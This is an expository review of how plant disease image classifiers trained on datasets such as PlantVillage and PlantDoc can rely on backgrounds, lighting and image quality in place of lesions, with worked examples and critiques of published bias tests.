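# Plant disease classifiers that rely on backgrounds and image quality instead of lesions

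## What a plant disease classifier learns from, and what counts as a shortcut

A plant disease classifier takes a photograph of a plant, usually of a single leaf, and returns the name of a disease or the answer "healthy". It is meant mostly for farmers and agricultural advisers who have a phone but no plant pathologist nearby. Most of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks, image-recognition models that learn which visual features to use from labelled examples. They do extremely well on photographs like those in their training collection. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, found that most papers on the largest public collection reported accuracies above 98%. The classifiers often do much worse on photographs from elsewhere.

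A pathologist would diagnose a plant from its lesion features, the visible signs of disease on the tissue, such as spots, mould, yellowing and diffuse mottling. A network may use these features too, but its training does not require this. The sheet behind the leaf, the light, the camera and the sharpness of the picture can also predict the label, and a network that relies on them may become less accurate when the camera or field changes.

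### How training works

Toda and Okura (2019), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Diagnose Plant Disease*, trained a network of the usual kind. Its input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer slides a set of small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a map with high values wherever the picture contains the pattern that the filter matches, such as an edge or a patch of a certain colour. Later layers apply further filters to these maps, so the patterns become larger and more complex. At the end the network averages each map over the whole picture, which leaves 2,048 numbers. For every class k it multiplies these numbers by a set of weights and adds them up to a score z(k). A last step turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

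p(k) = exp z(k) / Σⱼ exp z(j)

A class is normally a pair of crop and condition, such as "potato, late blight" or "apple, healthy".

The filters and weights start as random numbers. The network processes a batch of photographs (128 in this case), and the training program computes a loss for each one, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network assigns to the labelled class y. The loss is 0.69 if that probability is 0.5, and 0.01 if it is 0.99. The back-propagation algorithm then calculates how a small change in each filter and weight would alter the loss, and an optimiser shifts them all slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this thousands of times.

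The label applies to the whole picture and does not indicate where the lesion is, or even which pixels belong to the leaf. If most leaves of one class lay on a bluish sheet, a filter for the bluish tint would lower the loss just as a filter for brown rings would, and after the averaging step both would contribute to the score in the same way. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue more generally in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that this kind of training picks up any feature that suffices to tell the classes apart in the training data.

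A network that uses the background can also use lesion features. Toda and Okura visualised what their network responded to and concluded that it had captured the colours and textures of particular lesions. But a network's score is a sum, so it can combine evidence from the lesion with evidence from the background sheet, and you can't tell from its accuracy how much each contributes.

### PlantVillage and PlantDoc

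PlantVillage is one of two collections that recur throughout this literature. Hughes and Salathé (2015) released it in *An open access repository of images on plant health*. It holds 54,309 photographs of 14 crops in 38 classes, though later papers count 54,305 or 54,306. Two technicians took most of the pictures at research stations of American universities. They picked leaves from field trials of crops infected with one disease, laid each leaf on grey or black paper, and photographed it outdoors, in sun or under cloud. They typically took four to seven pictures of each leaf, turning it between shots, with a compact camera on its automatic setting. The team then cropped away much of the background and turned every leaf tip upwards. Researchers usually call such pictures laboratory images, although these were taken outdoors.

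The labels are probably accurate, because expert pathologists made the diagnoses and had often infected the plants themselves. But the classes are very uneven in size, ranging from 152 images of healthy potato leaves to 5,507 of oranges with citrus greening. Guessing all 38 classes equally often gives an accuracy of 2.6% (uniform chance), while always answering "citrus greening" gives about 10% (the majority baseline).

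PlantDoc is smaller and messier than PlantVillage. Singh, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *PlantDoc*, wanted pictures of plants in natural surroundings but could not afford the fieldwork, so they downloaded about 20,900 images from Google Images and Ecosia, using the PlantVillage class names as search terms. Four people sorted the images using the text on the source websites and guidelines from the American Phytopathological Society. They removed laboratory pictures, and two people checked every image. After the team dropped classes with fewer than 50 images, 2,598 images remained, covering 13 crops and 27 classes (17 diseased, 10 healthy). Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, used a version with 2,569 images.

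Singh and colleagues warn that they lacked extensive expertise in plant disease, so some PlantDoc labels may be wrong. Bacterial spot and Septoria leaf spot on tomato, for example, are hard to tell apart by eye. *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition* (2026) reports removing duplicate images that appeared in different PlantDoc classes, which supports the warning. No classifier can match both labels when the same picture has two. A poor score on PlantDoc therefore reflects both model errors and label errors. PlantDoc's images also come from the web, and may differ from the photos farmers routinely take with their phones.

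### The 2016 experiment and its 31%

The contrast between high scores on a classifier's own dataset and low scores on other images goes back to the first large study on PlantVillage. In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016) worried that their networks might learn the "inherent biases" of the collection instead of the diseases, so they prepared three versions of every picture: the colour original, a grey version, and a segmented version in which a script had blacked out everything except the leaf. They combined these with two network designs (AlexNet and the deeper GoogLeNet), two starting points (random weights, or weights from prior training on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs) and five ways of dividing the images between training and testing. Each of the 60 resulting configurations ran for 30 passes through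 its training images. Many leaves appear in several pictures, so they used records covering 41,112 of the 54,306 images to keep all pictures of the same leaf together in either the training set or the test set.

Accuracy on held-out PlantVillage images, in per cent, for the strongest and the weakest combination of network and starting point:

| Network and starting point | Share used for training | Colour | Grey | Segmented |
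|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet weights | 80% | 99.35 | 97.98 | 99.24 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet weights | 20% | 98.21 | 95.64 | 98.08 |
| AlexNet, random weights | 80% | 97.82 | 94.52 | 97.23 |
| AlexNet, random weights | 20% | 91.30 | 85.53 | 89.69 |

The best network trained and tested on pictures without backgrounds scored a tenth of a percentage point below its counterpart trained and tested on pictures with them. This shows that a network can do without the background, but not whether the network that had the background used it. Segmentation also left some traces of how the team took the pictures, since light and focus affect the leaf as well as the paper behind it. The segmentation script did correct colour casts, which Mohanty and colleagues describe as "very strong in some of the subsets" of PlantVillage, but these remained in the colour version.

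Other researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same small difference. Lee, Goëau and colleagues (2020), in *Attention-Based Recurrent Neural Network for Plant Disease Classification*, take the lack of improvement after segmentation as confirmation that networks depend on the background. That does not follow, because a network that did not use the background would have produced the same result.

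In a more telling test, Mohanty and colleagues used pictures from other sources. They gathered 121 images through Bing and 119 from IPM Images, an online archive, and checked them by eye. Accuracy over the 38 classes was 31.40% on the Bing set and 31.69% on the IPM set. The correct class was among the network's five most probable answers in 52.89% and 65.61% of cases, respectively. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for accuracy on the Bing set runs from about 24% to 40%. The figures may also slightly overstate the method's accuracy. The best model was a segmented-image network for one set and a colour network for the other, which suggests that the team chose each by its score on the same images used to report accuracy.

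Part of the difficulty was identifying the crop, which a grower already knows. With the crop given, and counting only crops with at least two classes, accuracy rose to 47.8% on the Bing set and 54.5% on the IPM set, compared with 22.5% and 31.4% for guessing.

Mohanty and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to the different conditions under which the images from outside PlantVillage were taken. They also pointed out that PlantVillage shows only single leaves, face up, on a uniform background, while many diseases appear on other parts of the plant. They wrote that more, and more varied, images "alone will be sufficient to substantially increase the accuracy". The abstract of their April 2016 preprint includes the 31.4%, but the abstract of the journal version, published that September, gives only the 99.35%.

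Noyan objects that such a large drop could equally point to a bias built into the collection, in which case more data would not help. He later allows that new images can help if researchers collect them with great care. The experiment cannot settle the dispute, because the background, light, camera and viewpoint all changed at once between PlantVillage and the web pictures, and probably the stage of the disease and the reliability of the labels did too. Dalal and colleagues reasonably describe the result as consistent with reliance on acquisition conditions, but not as a test of the background. The gap was still there a decade later, when *TinyCNN* (2026) reported a standard network falling from 99.77% on PlantVillage to 28.57% on PlantDoc.

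### Shortcut, background bias and capture bias

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the data at hand because of an accidental correlation and fails when that correlation changes. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. On test pictures where position was no longer tied to shape, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned positions. The researchers intended the network to use shape, but at least two other features also separated the original pictures: the object's position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller).

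Bias is a property of the data, whereas a shortcut is something a trained model has learned to use. A network trained on biased data may rely on the resulting shortcut heavily, slightly or not at all. Background bias is a correlation between the disease label and what surrounds the leaf, as when most pictures of one disease show bare soil and most pictures of another show grass. Capture bias is a correlation between the label and the conditions under which the image was made: place, day, light, camera, distance, backing sheet and file processing.

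Papers differ in how they separate background bias from capture bias. *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0* (2026), for instance, counts illumination and capture setup as background bias. The distinction is useful in practice because cutting out the leaf removes the background but doesn't change the lighting or focus on the leaf itself. Noyan argues that PlantVillage, with its plain paper backgrounds, should have little background bias but considerable capture bias. He supports this with a model that reached 49.0% accuracy using only eight pixels from the edge of each image.

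### Evidence outside the lesion

Some features outside the lesion are legitimate evidence. Healthy tissue helps identify the crop, which is part of the label, so a network that uses leaf shape or veins is not necessarily taking a shortcut. Crop recognition is a large part of the task in PlantVillage. Five of the 14 crops (blueberry, orange, raspberry, soybean and squash) have only one class each, so recognising the plant gives the full label for about 26% of the images. Based on the class counts of Hughes and Salathé, a program that recognised every crop perfectly but could not detect disease would score about 57% by always choosing the crop's most frequent class. The benchmark's rules would allow this, but the program would be of no use to a grower.

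Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on what the label names. Lee and colleagues relabelled PlantVillage by disease alone and left bell pepper out of the training images. Their GoogLeNet reached 99.17% on test leaves from the other crops but 18.98% on pepper, even though the only pepper disease in the collection, bacterial spot, also appeared on other crops in training. The strongest responses in their visualisations were mostly to healthy features, especially veins. Relying on such features is a shortcut when the label names only the disease. One weakness of the test is that the pepper pictures may differ from the others in where and on what day they were taken, as well as in species.

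Context with a real link to disease is harder to judge. Temperature, humidity, soil moisture and leaf wetness all affect whether a disease develops, and Hilal, Sofi and Goel (2026), in *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets*, want classifiers to take such measurements as inputs alongside the image. An agronomist would consider them too. But a network that relies on wet soil or droplets in the photograph is estimating the risk of disease, and it may call a healthy leaf diseased because it rained. The link can also differ between regions and seasons. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar medical case, in which a network identified the hospital from marks on X-ray scans and combined this with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. The rates were real, but the network still did badly on scans from new hospitals. Context seems defensible as a separate input that users know about and can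 check, but much less so when it secretly affects a diagnosis that appears to be based on the leaf.

The conditions under which a photo was taken are a clear case of a spurious cue. The colour of the background paper, the camera's automatic settings and the sharpness of the file have no bearing on whether a plant is ill, so any correlation between them and the disease label comes from how the photography was organised.

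An in-distribution test, which uses held-out images from the same collection, cannot separate these kinds of evidence. The test images have the same mix of crops and surroundings as the training images, and they were taken under the same protocol, as *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (2026) notes of PlantVillage. Every cue that predicted the label in training therefore predicts it again in the test, and a network that relies on the background paper can score as well as one that relies on the lesion.

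## How backgrounds and image quality come to predict the disease label

Backgrounds and image quality correlate with the disease label because of how teams organise their work, not because photographers choose a backing sheet or camera setting to suit the disease. Plants with a known disease are hard to find in large numbers, so a team that gains access to a diseased plot takes many pictures there before moving on to the next disease, in another plot or on another day. The light, camera settings and surroundings therefore change along with the disease.

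### One disease, a few photo sessions

Pictures from one photo session (one farm or greenhouse on one day) share the weather, the camera, the backing sheet and the photographer's habits. If a disease appears in only a few sessions, the visual traits of those sessions become typical of that disease's pictures. A random split assigns individual pictures to the training set or the test set, so pictures from most sessions, with the same traits, end up in both.

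Teams tend to choose this arrangement because they need many images. In Penn State's announcement of the PlantVillage images, Kelsee Baranowski, who helped make them, praised field trials with deliberately infected crops "because it allows us to get a sufficiently high number of images". Newer collections are made similarly. For the radish, potato and pointed gourd pictures in *AgroVisNet* (2026), local agronomists picked out the diseased plots in advance, and the team photographed each specimen from five angles with one of two phones. The lighting was controlled, which should make the sessions more alike. *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026) took its labels from the field plots, each of which had a single disease and a record of inoculation. The paper warns that its scores apply to single frames and do not show that the system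 generalises to new plants, rows or sessions.

When researchers infect a plot on purpose, they get the most reliable disease label available, but the images with that label come from one patch of ground.

Kang (2026), in *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session*, measured how closely disease labels can be tied to the session in which the images were taken. One of the datasets, Crop Disease Diagnosis, has 5,767 images of six Korean greenhouse crops in 25 classes, and each image comes with a series of sensor readings from the greenhouse. There are only 780 different series, so most images share one with other images. Among the shared series, 98.6% belong to a single date and 98.4% to a single disease. In four of the 25 classes, all the images in the class come from a single date.

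Kang then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on only the date and time of each photograph. Kang scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 combines the share of its images that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's answers for that class that are right. On a random split, the random forest scored 0.899, while always naming the most common class scores 0.014. An earlier study had reported 0.904 on its own split of the same dataset, for a model that used both images and sensor data. On that split, the random forest scored 0.910 using only the date and time.

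When Kang kept all images with the same sensor series on one side of the split, the date and time gave a score of 0.595. This probably still overstates how well they predict the label, because each date has about 12 series on average, so a test image could share its date with training images.

The date and time are less predictive of the class in Kang's other dataset, which has 274,000 records from 24 farms. Within seven crops, they predicted the class with 67.7% accuracy on average, compared with 35.9% for always guessing the most frequent class. Both datasets are Korean, and it is unknown how far the pattern holds elsewhere.

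These forests used no images. They show that the label is correlated with the session, but an image classifier can exploit this only if the images reveal the session. Kang provides some indirect evidence that they do. An image-only network on the larger dataset reached a macro-F1 of 0.823 on a random split and 0.762 when whole dates were excluded from its training images. One would expect this drop if the network recognised dates, but new dates can also bring different weather and stages of disease.

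The same concern applies to *A grapevine leaves dataset for early detection and classification of esca disease* (Alessandrini, Calero Fuentes Rivera and colleagues, 2021), a collection of vineyard images for recognising esca, a common and damaging grapevine disease. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Grapevine Research*, reports that the collection has 1,770 images from three devices and that accuracy on the test images was 99.48%. According to the review, the team added altered copies of the photographs to the collection before dividing it into training and test sets. One version of a photograph could then be in the training set and another in the test set, which would make the training and test conditions match as closely as possible.

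In *Towards rigorous dataset quality standards for deep learning tasks in precision agriculture*, Carraro and Marinello (2025) examine how one team collected an esca dataset in an open field. They warn that backgrounds can differ consistently between diseased and healthy leaves in both the training and test images.

### A worked example with two diseases

A hypothetical example shows why training would favour a background cue even when the lesions are informative. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of leaves with disease A and disease B. The network can extract a cue from the lesions that indicates the correct disease in 85% of the photographs. Most A leaves lie on grey paper and most B leaves on black, so the paper's colour indicates the correct disease in 90%. Within each disease, the two cues' errors are independent.

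Under these assumptions there is a best way to combine the cues. Each gets a weight equal to its log-odds, the logarithm of how often it is right divided by how often it is wrong:

lesion: ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73

sheet: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

The rule adds the weights of all cues that point to A, subtracts the weights of all cues that point to B, and predicts A if the total is positive. A network's training loss is lowest when the difference between its two scores, z(A) − z(B), equals this total, so training pushes the network towards these weights.

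If both cues point to A, the total is 3.93, which corresponds to a probability of 98%. If the lesion points to B and the sheet to A, the total is still positive, just under 0.5, and the answer is A with a probability of 61%. The rule follows the sheet whenever the two conflict. In 1,000 photographs the cases divide as follows:

| Lesion cue | Sheet | Photographs | Answer of the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
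| Right | Right | 765 | Right |
| Right | Wrong | 85 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 135 | Right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | Wrong |

The best rule is right 900 times, as often as a rule that uses only the sheet, because the lesion cue changes its confidence but never its answer. A rule that used only the lesion would be right 850 times, so an in-distribution test would rank it below the sheet-only rule even though it is better at diagnosis.

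If the classifier is used where growers put leaves on whatever paper they have, the sheet carries no information about the disease, and accuracy is 50%. If the habit is reversed, with most A leaves on black and most B leaves on grey, accuracy falls to 10%. The lesion rule is 85% accurate in both places. The classifier is also overconfident. Where the sheet carries no information, it conflicts with the lesions half the time, and in those cases the classifier's confidence is 61% but its accuracy is 15%.

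The result depends on which cue is stronger. If the lesion cue had been right in 95% of photographs, its weight would have been 2.94 and the rule would have followed the lesion whenever the two cues conflicted. Real lesions also vary, from typical rings covering a leaf, which are strong evidence, to two faint specks, which are very weak evidence. A network of this kind would therefore rely on the paper background mostly in early or ambiguous cases, which are arguably the ones where a grower most needs help.

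### Eight pixels from the edge of the picture

The example assumes that the sheet differs between diseases. Noyan's 2022 experiment on PlantVillage appears to be the first to measure this directly. He reduced each 256-by-256-pixel image to eight pixels (the four corners and the midpoints of the four sides), about 0.01% of the picture. He then trained a random forest, using a standard software library's default settings, on a random 80% of the images and tested it on the other 20%. It predicted the correct class, out of 38, for 49.0% of the test images.

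As a control, he applied the same procedure to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits centred on a uniform background. The eight pixels gave 11.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing at random among the ten digits and about 11% for always answering with the most common one. This shows that the procedure does not produce high scores by itself. However, the edge of an MNIST image is nearly always plain black, which makes the control easy to pass. Photographs taken with randomly assigned backgrounds would have been a harder and more informative comparison.

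The 49.0% accuracy from the eight pixels is almost five times the 10.1% that comes from always guessing the most common class. Noyan compares it with the uniform chance of 2.6%, which is too low a baseline because PlantVillage's classes vary so much in size.

It is less certain whether the edge pixels identify the disease or just the crop. Recognising the crop alone could give about 57% accuracy on PlantVillage, so if the team photographed each crop at its own time and place, the edge pixels could reach 49.0% largely by telling crops apart. That would still be a shortcut, because the colour of the background paper has nothing to do with the species. Noyan does not report accuracy within each crop, so it is unclear how well the background separates early blight from late blight on tomato.

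The random split scatters the several pictures of each leaf across the training and test sets, so many test images show the same leaf as a training image, on the same paper and taken shortly before or after. Keeping each leaf's pictures together might have lowered the figure, but no one has reported by how much. Noyan also states that the eight pixels contain no information about disease. That is true only if all eight fall outside the leaf, and a few may have landed on plant tissue because the team had cropped the pictures and some leaves are long.

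There are also reasons to think the 49.0% is too low. He did not tune the forest, and it used only a tiny fraction of the background. A convolutional network can use the whole sheet, including its texture and shadows, and the effects of the same light on the leaf. Either way, the figure measures a bias in the data, not how much a network relies on that bias.

Noyan drew a stronger conclusion, that models trained on PlantVillage will lose much of their accuracy even on new pictures taken under similar conditions. This is plausible, but he did not test it.

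### Why the leaf carries the marks of the session

Cutting out the leaf does not cure the trouble, because the leaf and the paper share the same light, lens and software. To a good approximation, the value that a camera records for one pixel in one colour channel is a product:

recorded value = strength of the light × share of it that the surface reflects × gain of the camera

Lighting and the camera affect the leaf as well as the background. If cloud cover or automatic white balance lowers the red channel by a tenth, it does so for both the leaf and the paper behind it. Camera shake blurs both, although a lens can focus on one and miss the other. File compression also affects the whole image. A network that has learned to recognise a photo session by its colour cast can therefore often detect that cast from the leaf alone.

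Noyan tested this with blur. He used the original PlantVillage images, the segmented versions that Mohanty and colleagues had made, and a third set with only the background, which he obtained by subtracting the leaf. He computed one blur value for every image in each set and trained a separate random forest on each set of values. A single number gave these accuracies over 38 classes:

| Blur measured on | Accuracy (%) |
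|---|---|
| Whole image | 11.7 |
| Leaf only | 10.0 |
| Background only | 10.8 |

He took the similarity of the three figures, all well above 2.6%, as proof that removing the background does not remove the bias. The figures look much less impressive against the majority baseline of 10.1%, the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. The leaf's blur predicts the class slightly less accurately than that baseline, and the whole image's blur is only 1.6 points more accurate.

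Random guessing in proportion to class frequency is a better comparison here than the majority baseline. With default settings, each tree in the forest keeps splitting the training images until it has separated nearly all of them, so a test image gets roughly the class of the training image with the nearest blur value. If blur were unrelated to class, this would amount to picking a label at random from the collection, which is correct with a probability equal to the sum of the squared class shares, or about 4.7% for PlantVillage. The observed accuracy of 10.0% to 11.7% is about twice that, so blur seems to carry a little information about the label, though far too little to be useful alone.

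The leaf-only blur value may also reflect the plant as much as the camera. Noyan does not name his blur measure, and most such measures respond to any fine detail, including mildew, spots and veins. The segmented pictures have black backgrounds, so the leaf's outline may add a strong edge that depends on the leaf's shape. The evidence for capture bias inside the leaf therefore comes more from how cameras work than from this test.

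### How to measure image quality

The usual blur measure is the variance of the Laplacian. *TrueImage* (2020), a system that checks the photographs patients send to dermatologists, defines it for a patch P of a picture. The Laplacian adds up how sharply the brightness bends in the horizontal and vertical directions:

L(x, y) = ∂²P/∂x² + ∂²P/∂y²

On a grid of pixels, a standard approximation is the sum of the four neighbours minus four times the pixel itself:

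L(x, y) ≈ P(x+1, y) + P(x−1, y) + P(x, y+1) + P(x, y−1) − 4P(x, y)

The score is the variance of L over the N pixels, where L̄ is their mean:

V = (1/N) Σ (L(x, y) − L̄)²

A high V indicates a sharp picture. A row of pixels that crosses the edge of a spot might have brightness values 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100, which give second differences of 0, 100, −100 and 0. If blur spreads the edge out to 0, 0, 25, 50, 75, 100, 100, the second differences become 25, 0, 0, 0 and −25. The sum of their squares falls from 20,000 to 1,250, a factor of 16, even though the total change in brightness is the same.

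A second family of measures uses the Fourier transform, which splits a picture into coarse and fine patterns, to check how strong the fine patterns are. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of an AI Support Tool* (2022), also about photographs sent to doctors, computes both kinds of measure. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), a study of magnified pictures of skin lesions, the Laplacian and a related wavelet measure separated blurred images from sharp ones well. The Fourier measure was not very effective for blur, but it could pick out pictures in which hair covered the lesion.

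These scores measure any detail in the image, so a hairy leaf in poor focus can score higher than a smooth leaf in perfect focus. *TrueImage* reduces this problem by measuring only small patches that are at least 90% skin. The equivalent in a crop dataset would be to compare patches of healthy tissue from a single species, or patches of the bare sheet.

Other properties of a picture can mark a session or a source in the same way:

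| Property | A common way to measure it | How it can follow a session or source |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | For each pixel, the largest of the red, green and blue values minus the smallest, divided by the largest; then the average over the image | Weather, white balance and a phone's colour processing shift all pictures of a session together |
| Noise | The spread of brightness within areas that ought to be uniform, such as plain paper | In dim light the camera amplifies a weak signal and its random errors with it |
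| Resolution | Width and height in pixels, together with a check for fine detail | One source supplies small web images and another full-size camera files |
| Compression | File size per pixel, or jumps in brightness along the borders of the 8-by-8 blocks that JPEG uses | Websites, apps and dataset publishers save files with different settings |

Resolution needs an extra check because enlarging a small file adds pixels but no detail. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), a study of microscope images, attributes pixelation to enlarging a picture beyond its true resolution, defocus to inaccurate autofocus, and motion blur to movement during the exposure. Shrinking every image to 224 pixels before training removes many of these traces, but a blurred or heavily compressed original can still look different from a clean one after shrinking.

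Any of these properties becomes an image-quality cue when it differs between classes. For example, *AgroVisNet* stored each picture at the native resolution of the phone that took it. This is harmless if both phones photographed every disease equally often. If one phone had taken most of the radish pictures and the other most of the potato pictures, the traces of each phone would help a classifier identify the crop.

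Researchers have rarely measured how well image quality predicts the disease label in crop datasets. Noyan's blur test is the clearest attempt, but it covers only one property in one collection. Comparable tests of noise, compression or resolution are hard to find. A convincing test would train a simple classifier on several quality measures, keep all pictures of the same leaf in either the training set or the test set, and compare the score for each crop with the score from always guessing that crop's most common label.

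At least one team has looked for background bias and reported none. *Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026) assembled 24,950 images of 34 crops and 116 diseases from existing datasets. The team separated leaf from background by colour, counted the background pixels in 30 hue bands and compared the average distributions between classes. They found no disease strongly associated with a distinctive background colour.

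This is evidence that the problem need not be severe in every collection, but the check was narrow. Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel, so it barely describes the grey or black paper on which the PlantVillage leaves lie, and it doesn't measure sharpness or brightness. A classifier can also combine many differences that each look small in a comparison of averages. Training a classifier on the background alone, as Noyan did, would have been a stronger test.

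### When poor quality hides the symptoms

Most research on image quality treats poor quality as damage to the image. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) degraded the test pictures of four image classifiers with blur, noise, changed contrast and two kinds of compression. Blur and noise reduced accuracy the most. This can happen even when quality isn't correlated with class, because a blurred picture has lost some of the detail that the network would have used.

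Ahmed, Asif and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to leaves in *Image Quality Assessment for Foliar Disease Identification (AgroPath)*. They trained one network to judge picture quality and reject poor photographs, and a second to diagnose the rest. The filter discarded 41 of 227 pictures from outside PlantVillage. The two versions of the system scored 99.42% and 98.38% on the rest, while the team's earlier system, which diagnosed all the pictures, scored 82.47%.

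The gain is smaller than it looks. The lower of the two scores corresponds to 183 correct answers out of the 186 accepted pictures, which is 81% of the original 227. The 99.42% figure is doubtful, because no whole number of correct answers out of 186 or 227 produces it. The new system correctly diagnosed about as many photographs as the old one, and mainly replaced wrong answers with requests for a better picture. Growers may well prefer that, but it doesn't show that the network recognises disease any better. The classifier had also changed along with the filter.

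Poor image quality can lower accuracy on an in-distribution test by hiding symptoms, but it can also raise accuracy if the blur itself helps the network identify the disease. A filter like that of Ahmed and colleagues addresses only the hidden symptoms. If all pictures of one disease are slightly blurred but acceptable, they all pass the filter, and the blur still predicts the label. If the filter rejects more pictures of one disease than of another, it can also change the correlation between image quality and disease that the next network learns from.

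The two effects can also reinforce each other. Suppose poor focus lowers the accuracy of the lesion cue in the earlier example to 70%. The cue's weight falls from 1.73 to 0.85, while the sheet's colour keeps its weight of 2.20 because it is still as easy to see. When the cues conflict, the best rule now gives the class indicated by the sheet a probability of 79%, up from 61%. Blurred training photographs can therefore make a network rely more on the background even if every class is equally blurred.

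### How merging datasets adds a shortcut

Adding pictures from other sources helps if it brings more variety to every class. But teams often add a source because it supplies missing diseases, and the source's typical backgrounds and image quality then predict those diseases.

Noyan gives the best-documented case. In 2018 Konstantinos Ferentinos published results on an extended PlantVillage collection with 58 classes instead of 38, with a reported accuracy of 99.53%. The images are not public, so Noyan worked from the published description and counted where each class came from:

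| Source of the class's images | Classes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Field only | 18 | 31% |
| Laboratory only | 28 | 48% |
| Both | 12 | 21% |

Noyan expects a network to tell these classes apart easily by learning the difference between field and laboratory pictures. Knowing the source would narrow the choice but not identify the disease. Recognising a field picture would rule out the 28 laboratory classes and leave 30, and recognising a laboratory picture would rule out 18 and leave 40. This shortcut does most harm where two diseases that look alike come from different sources, because the network can then separate them without learning the subtle difference between their lesions. Noyan's count does not show how many such pairs the collection contains.

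The source of a picture can also help predict the disease in the 12 mixed classes if their proportions of field and laboratory pictures differ. If 90% of the pictures of one disease came from the field and 90% of the pictures of another came from the laboratory, the source would predict the right disease 90% of the time. The backing sheet in the worked example is just as predictive, and the best rule would treat the source in the same way.

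Merged collections remain common. *CLAP Convolutional Lightweight Autoencoder for Plant Disease Classification* (2026) combines many datasets covering 22 plants, photographed under varied conditions and mainly in different Indian states. It splits each plant's classes into training and test images at the same ratio. This keeps the classes in proportion, but the test images still come from the same sources as the training images.

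Public collections may also overlap. *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) tested a classifier trained on PlantVillage maize leaves against another public maize dataset, and found near-duplicates of the training images in it. The paper scored these near-duplicates separately from 336 diseased leaves that were new to the classifier. Merging the two collections and splitting them at random would have put copies of the same photograph in both the training and test sets.

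*CropCop* (2026), which audits a merged collection of 120 classes, argues that accuracies on different plant datasets can't be meaningfully ranked, because the mix of sources, the treatment of duplicates and the way the data is split all change what accuracy measures.

Noyan recommends that, before taking any photographs, researchers list the factors that could interfere and either hold each one constant or assign it at random. For a merged collection, this means that each class has pictures from every source in about the same proportions. The source then doesn't help predict the disease, even if pictures from different sources look very different.

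## Tests that show the model only part of the image

The most direct way to test whether a classifier relies on the background is to remove the leaf from the image and measure how much accuracy remains. Researchers have done this with two kinds of model, and the two sets of results show different things.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A researcher can train a new model on backgrounds alone. If it beats guessing on held-out backgrounds, the backgrounds contain information about the label. Noyan's eight-pixel experiment was a test of this kind. To test an ordinary disease classifier, the researcher has to train it on whole images and then show it only backgrounds. If it still beats guessing, it has learned to connect backgrounds with labels.

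In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) ran both tests on everyday photographs from ImageNet. They sorted the photographs into nine broad classes of equal size, such as dog, bird and vehicle, so random guessing would score 11.1%. Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached about 40% to 50%. Five networks trained on whole pictures from the nine classes scored 41.5% to 45.7% when tested on backgrounds alone. Five others, trained on the full ImageNet collection, scored 11.9% to 20.7% on the same backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the second group had learned to use so much less of the information in the backgrounds.

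*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) found a similar gap in natural language inference (NLI), where models judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model that sees only part of the input often scores well on this task. But when the researchers edited the context so that such a model would fail, models trained on the full input still mostly succeeded. The paper treats a high partial-input score as a warning sign, not as proof that full-input models ignore the rest of the input.

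Many earlier background tests measured only whether the background contained information that could predict the label. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes one in which a network trained on blank-looking crops of 20 by 20 pixels reached about 87.8% accuracy, against 3.6% for uniform chance. That is strong evidence that the dataset is biased, but a network trained on whole images might have ignored those areas.

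### Small patches from eight plant datasets

Dalal and colleagues investigated what trained networks use in an image to classify it. They used eight public image collections, four of crop disease and the others of weeds, crops or flowers. On each collection, they trained four common convolutional networks (ResNet50V2, DenseNet121, InceptionV3 and VGG16), starting from ImageNet weights and using only whole images.

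They then cut five patches of 20 by 20 pixels from every test picture, one at each corner and one in the centre. Each patch covers less than 1% of a PlantVillage picture. They enlarged the patches to the network's input size, 224 or 299 pixels on a side, and counted a prediction as correct if it matched the label of the original picture. They did not train the networks any further. Testing four networks on five patch positions gave 20 accuracies for each dataset.

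Results for the four disease collections and for DeepWeeds, a collection of Australian weed photographs, in per cent:

| Dataset | Classes | Whole pictures, mean | Patches, mean | Patches, range | Uniform chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage | 15 | 87.5 | 12.9 | 9.1–19.1 | 6.7 |
| Cassava | 5 | 71.3 | 33.6 | 16.0–55.8 | 20.0 |
| Sugarcane | 11 | 77.5 | 16.9 | 11.4–22.8 | 9.1 |
| PlantDoc | 27 | 44.0 | 3.7 | 2.0–7.1 | 3.7 |
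| DeepWeeds | 9 | 68.1 | 51.7 | 51.3–55.0 | 11.1 |

Dalal and colleagues rated a dataset's contextual bias as high if the mean patch accuracy was at least 10 percentage points above uniform chance, moderate if it was at least 3 points above, and low otherwise. They rated Cassava and DeepWeeds high, PlantVillage and Sugarcane moderate, and PlantDoc low. They state that they chose the thresholds after seeing the spread of results.

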